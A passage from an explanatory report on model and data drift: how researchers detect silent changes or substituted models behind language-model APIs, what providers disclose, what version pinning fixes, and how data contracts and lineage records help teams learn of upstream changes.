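Without the artificial input, ordinary training reached 0.88. The invariance methods helped when the misleading relationship was strong, but they recovered only a small part of the lost performance, even though the table favors them by showing the best one, picked after the results were known. In the hardest case, choosing settings on the separate hospitals helped ordinary training far more than switching to any alternative method. A developer could imitate this by scrambling a suspect input in a copy of the data and choosing a model's settings on that copy, though this requires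 knowing which input to suspect.

In a similar experiment, the researchers added misleading noise to patients' recorded weight. Nearly all the methods did better when the training regions differed more from one another.

Even this test has gaps, because the change is artificial and affects only one or two inputs, and the study didn't include a model restricted to causal features. Reusing the faults that Leest and colleagues added to TableShift datasets, such as failed joins and missing fields, could fill some of these gaps. Nastl and Hardt have published their lists of causal features for many of the same tasks, so somebody could run both kinds of model on the faulty data and see under which faults each still performs well.

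## Are users told of changes, and is being told enough?

No model in those tests withstood every kind of change, so operators still depend on the people who make changes to tell them. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from language models that companies offer over the internet, because outsiders can send such a service the same question every hour and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a hospital's testing policy.

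### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

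However, all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a repeat of the test with 500 composite numbers that had no prime factor below 30. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was really checking for factors, so the change was mostly in the model's default guess.

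A revision of the paper mixes 500 primes with 500 composite numbers, and accuracy falls from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June model classified almost every number as composite, so it was right about half the time. The March model did better than the essay would suggest, probably because Chen and colleagues picked their composites at random, and most such numbers have an obvious factor such as 2 or 3.

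In their programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. As with the switch to Celsius, the main cause was a change in format, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but a company that fed its answers straight into another program would have seen most of them fail.

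Chen and colleagues openly compared the March and June models, which OpenAI offered as separate, dated versions. Their study shows how much an update can change, but it is often cited as evidence of unannounced changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, describes the fall from 52% to 10% as happening without any change of version. To find out whether services also change without notice, researchers have to test a service that is supposed to have stayed the same.

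### Comparing a service with the published model

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so that anyone can run the model or sell access to it. A customer who buys access from such a host can compare its answers with those of the original. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this:

1. Send the same prompts to the host and to your own copy of the published model, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
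2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and calculate the share of positions at which they have the same character. Average this over pairs from your copy, pairs from the host, and mixed pairs with one answer from each.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with both sets of answers from your own copy, to see how large a result chance can produce.

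Suppose two answers from your copy agree at 30% of positions on average, two from the host agree at 32%, and a pair with one from each agrees at 27%. The result is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.08. If the host ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each of which is one model as offered by one company. Nine companies ran them, and all were supposed to serve one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Only two of the companies disclosed any technique that could alter the answers. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this, and says that the team shared nothing with the company before publication.)

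Hosts' answers can differ without being worse. Many hosts compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run and can make it less accurate. *DiFR* (2025) also found large differences between hosts of a Llama model, but notes that harmless differences in set-up, such as another way of splitting text into tokens, can cause such differences too. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how much two hosts' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed.

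### Watching a service over time

The test can also compare a service's current behavior with its past behavior, but running it often is expensive. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $146 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces this to 14 cents. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Almost any change to a model's parameters shifts these probabilities slightly. In tests on models the researchers had altered, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

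Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier cases, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Nebius, one of the two that replied, added that it makes changes regularly.

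Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a method that detects changes from the answers alone. At its least random setting, a language model picks the most probable next token. For some prompts, two tokens are practically tied, so the answer varies between requests. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

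The researchers looked for five such prompts per endpoint, collected 50 answers to each, and then sent each prompt three times a day. If two tokens are still tied, a prompt's three daily answers will all agree a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening with all five prompts on the same day is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's public change log. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Customers could have learned of the switch from the log, but those who didn't read it could have kept requesting the old model without realizing they were getting the new one.

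Like other drift tests, these methods don't show whether a change did any harm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. In November 2025 it tracked the model Kimi K2 on several hosts. The service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, never changed, while DeepInfra's set off an alarm at nearly every check.

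### Substituted models

A customer may also want to know whether a service runs the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini more cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers found 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers used it directly, but only about 37% when they used it through the resellers.

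The results for these resellers are weak evidence about the main providers, but they matter to anyone who buys a model through an intermediary. Some resellers may substitute a cheaper model for only part of their traffic, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) includes a test that estimates the size of that share. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* addresses this by using questions that don't form a recognisable pattern.

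A model can change and still pass an identity check. The check in *KBF* (2026) tests what a model knows, and compressed versions of a model pass it. A customer whose software depends on exact formatting would also need one of the more sensitive tests. Cryptographic methods could give stronger guarantees than either kind of test, but *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that they work only if the provider takes part.

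### What providers promise

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they disclose after releasing a model. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
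| Documents fixed versions that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which fixed version each general name currently stands for | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes changes in a form that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| Discloses which dated version its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model they get is the one in its safety report | 0 of 9 |

Companies document new models and prices much more reliably than they document changes in how an existing model behaves. A general model name can also stay the same while the model behind it is replaced many times. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. It listed them all in its release notes, but a customer's program would have kept running with no sign that the model had changed.

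Outside audits can make up for some of this, but providers can discourage them. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language that could cover it. Only Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

### What a pinned version fixes

A customer can avoid most planned updates by pinning, which means asking for a fixed version of a model instead of a general name. *Test Before You Deploy* argues that companies should test a new model before adopting it, as they would a new version of any other software they depend on. Pinning makes this possible because the old version keeps running during the tests. In 2023, a company could have stayed on the March version of GPT-4 while it rewrote its software to remove the formatting marks.

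But a pinned version fixes only part of the service:

| Change | General name | Pinned version |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model | The customer may get it without asking | The customer keeps the old one |
| The provider changes its servers, chips or routing | Answers may change | Answers may change |
| The provider changes a safety filter | Answers may change | Answers may change |
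| The provider retires the version | The name usually moves to a newer model | Requests fail or go to another model |

The faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in the servers, so pinning the model would not have prevented them. The same pinned model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's service, unlike OpenAI's own, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

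There is one report of a pinned OpenAI model changing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which the August 2024 version of GPT-4o judged the work of other AI agents. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and model version, and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. Chance can't explain the difference, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the experiment's software, and OpenAI has not confirmed a change. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team had found no change in the same version between June and December 2025.

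Pinning also only postpones the update. In 2023, OpenAI kept its fixed versions for just a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. Retirement dates can depend on the seller. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku on its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September. A customer who follows only the developer's announcements could have the wrong date.

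### How teams inside an organisation find out

Outsiders can't audit a company's internal data, so the evidence about it comes mostly from interviews. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, the United States and parts of Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes others downstream, often much later. In one case, collaborators changed the format of a dataset without understanding how it would be used, and a medical robotics project lost four months of data.

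Many teams rely on alarms instead of notices. In their review of monitoring studies, Leest and colleagues describe a typical rule, which raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. Engineers usually choose such limits by judgement. A sale could easily set off this alarm, while a new definition of "premium" that moved 8% of accounts would not. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and found that teams stop responding to alarms that are often false.

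### Data contracts and lineage records

A data contract is a written agreement between the team that produces a dataset and the teams that use it. Software can check parts of it automatically, both before the producer releases a change and each time new data arrive. For the care homes' thermometers, it might look like this:

| Clause | What the contract promises | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
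| Schema | Each row has a home's number, a temperature and a time | All of it |
| Units | Temperatures are in Fahrenheit | Whether a label says so and the values are plausible for the season |
| Meaning | The temperature is the outdoor air temperature in the shade at the time shown | Almost nothing |
| Freshness | Readings arrive within 15 minutes | All of it, if the clocks are right |
| Owner | A named team at the supplier answers questions | Whether the address exists, but not whether anyone replies |
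| Notice period | The supplier gives 60 days' notice of any change to the above | Whether a change to the schema has a notice on file |

If a programmer at the supplier renames the temperature column, an automatic test can block the release until the users have agreed. A change of meaning within the same format is much harder to catch. For example, the supplier might start sending the average temperature over the past hour instead of the latest reading. The values would still arrive on time and be plausible outdoor temperatures in Fahrenheit, but on a hot afternoon they might peak at 93 instead of 95. The contract forbids this change without notice, but only someone who knows how the supplier calculates the number can tell that it has happened. A thermometer in a cabinet at a constant 95°F wouldn't reveal the change, because the average of a constant temperature equals the latest reading.

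The supplier also needs to know whom to notify, but Leest and colleagues found that knowledge of which data depend on which is often scattered across old documents and engineers' memories. A lineage record shows where each dataset comes from and where it goes. Software can build much of it from the queries that programs run on a database. In the health service, the record might show that the thermometer table feeds a daily summary, which feeds the heat model and a report on energy use. Before changing the table, its owner can follow the record forwards to find the heat model's team. If the model's scores look wrong, that team can follow the record back to the thermometers.

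A lineage record misses data used outside the database, such as a spreadsheet that an analyst downloads every Monday. It also doesn't show how the heat model would respond to a different kind of average, only that the model uses the temperature.

### Three ways a notice fails

Even when a user has a contract and a complete lineage record, the supplier may not know about a change. The thermometer company might buy its sensors from a chip maker that adjusts its manufacturing process without telling anyone. A reseller of language models also depends on other companies, and may not know that one of them has changed its servers. This is probably more common in longer supply chains, because if one company fails to pass on a notice, the companies after it never receive it.

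A supplier may also know about a change and think it doesn't matter. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change in a model hosted by Parasail. When they asked, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The model was supposed to be the same, so Parasail could reasonably have seen the switch as a routine repair. It probably was for most customers, but Parasail couldn't know whose software depended on the details of the model's answers.

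Finally, the notice may reach someone who can't judge how the change will affect the model. Suppose the thermometer company does announce its hourly averages 60 days ahead, as promised, and describes them as "more stable readings". The email goes to the health service's purchasing department, which knows the price and delivery dates haven't changed. The department has no reason to think a peak two degrees lower could mean missed emergencies, so it files the email, and the heat model's team never sees it.
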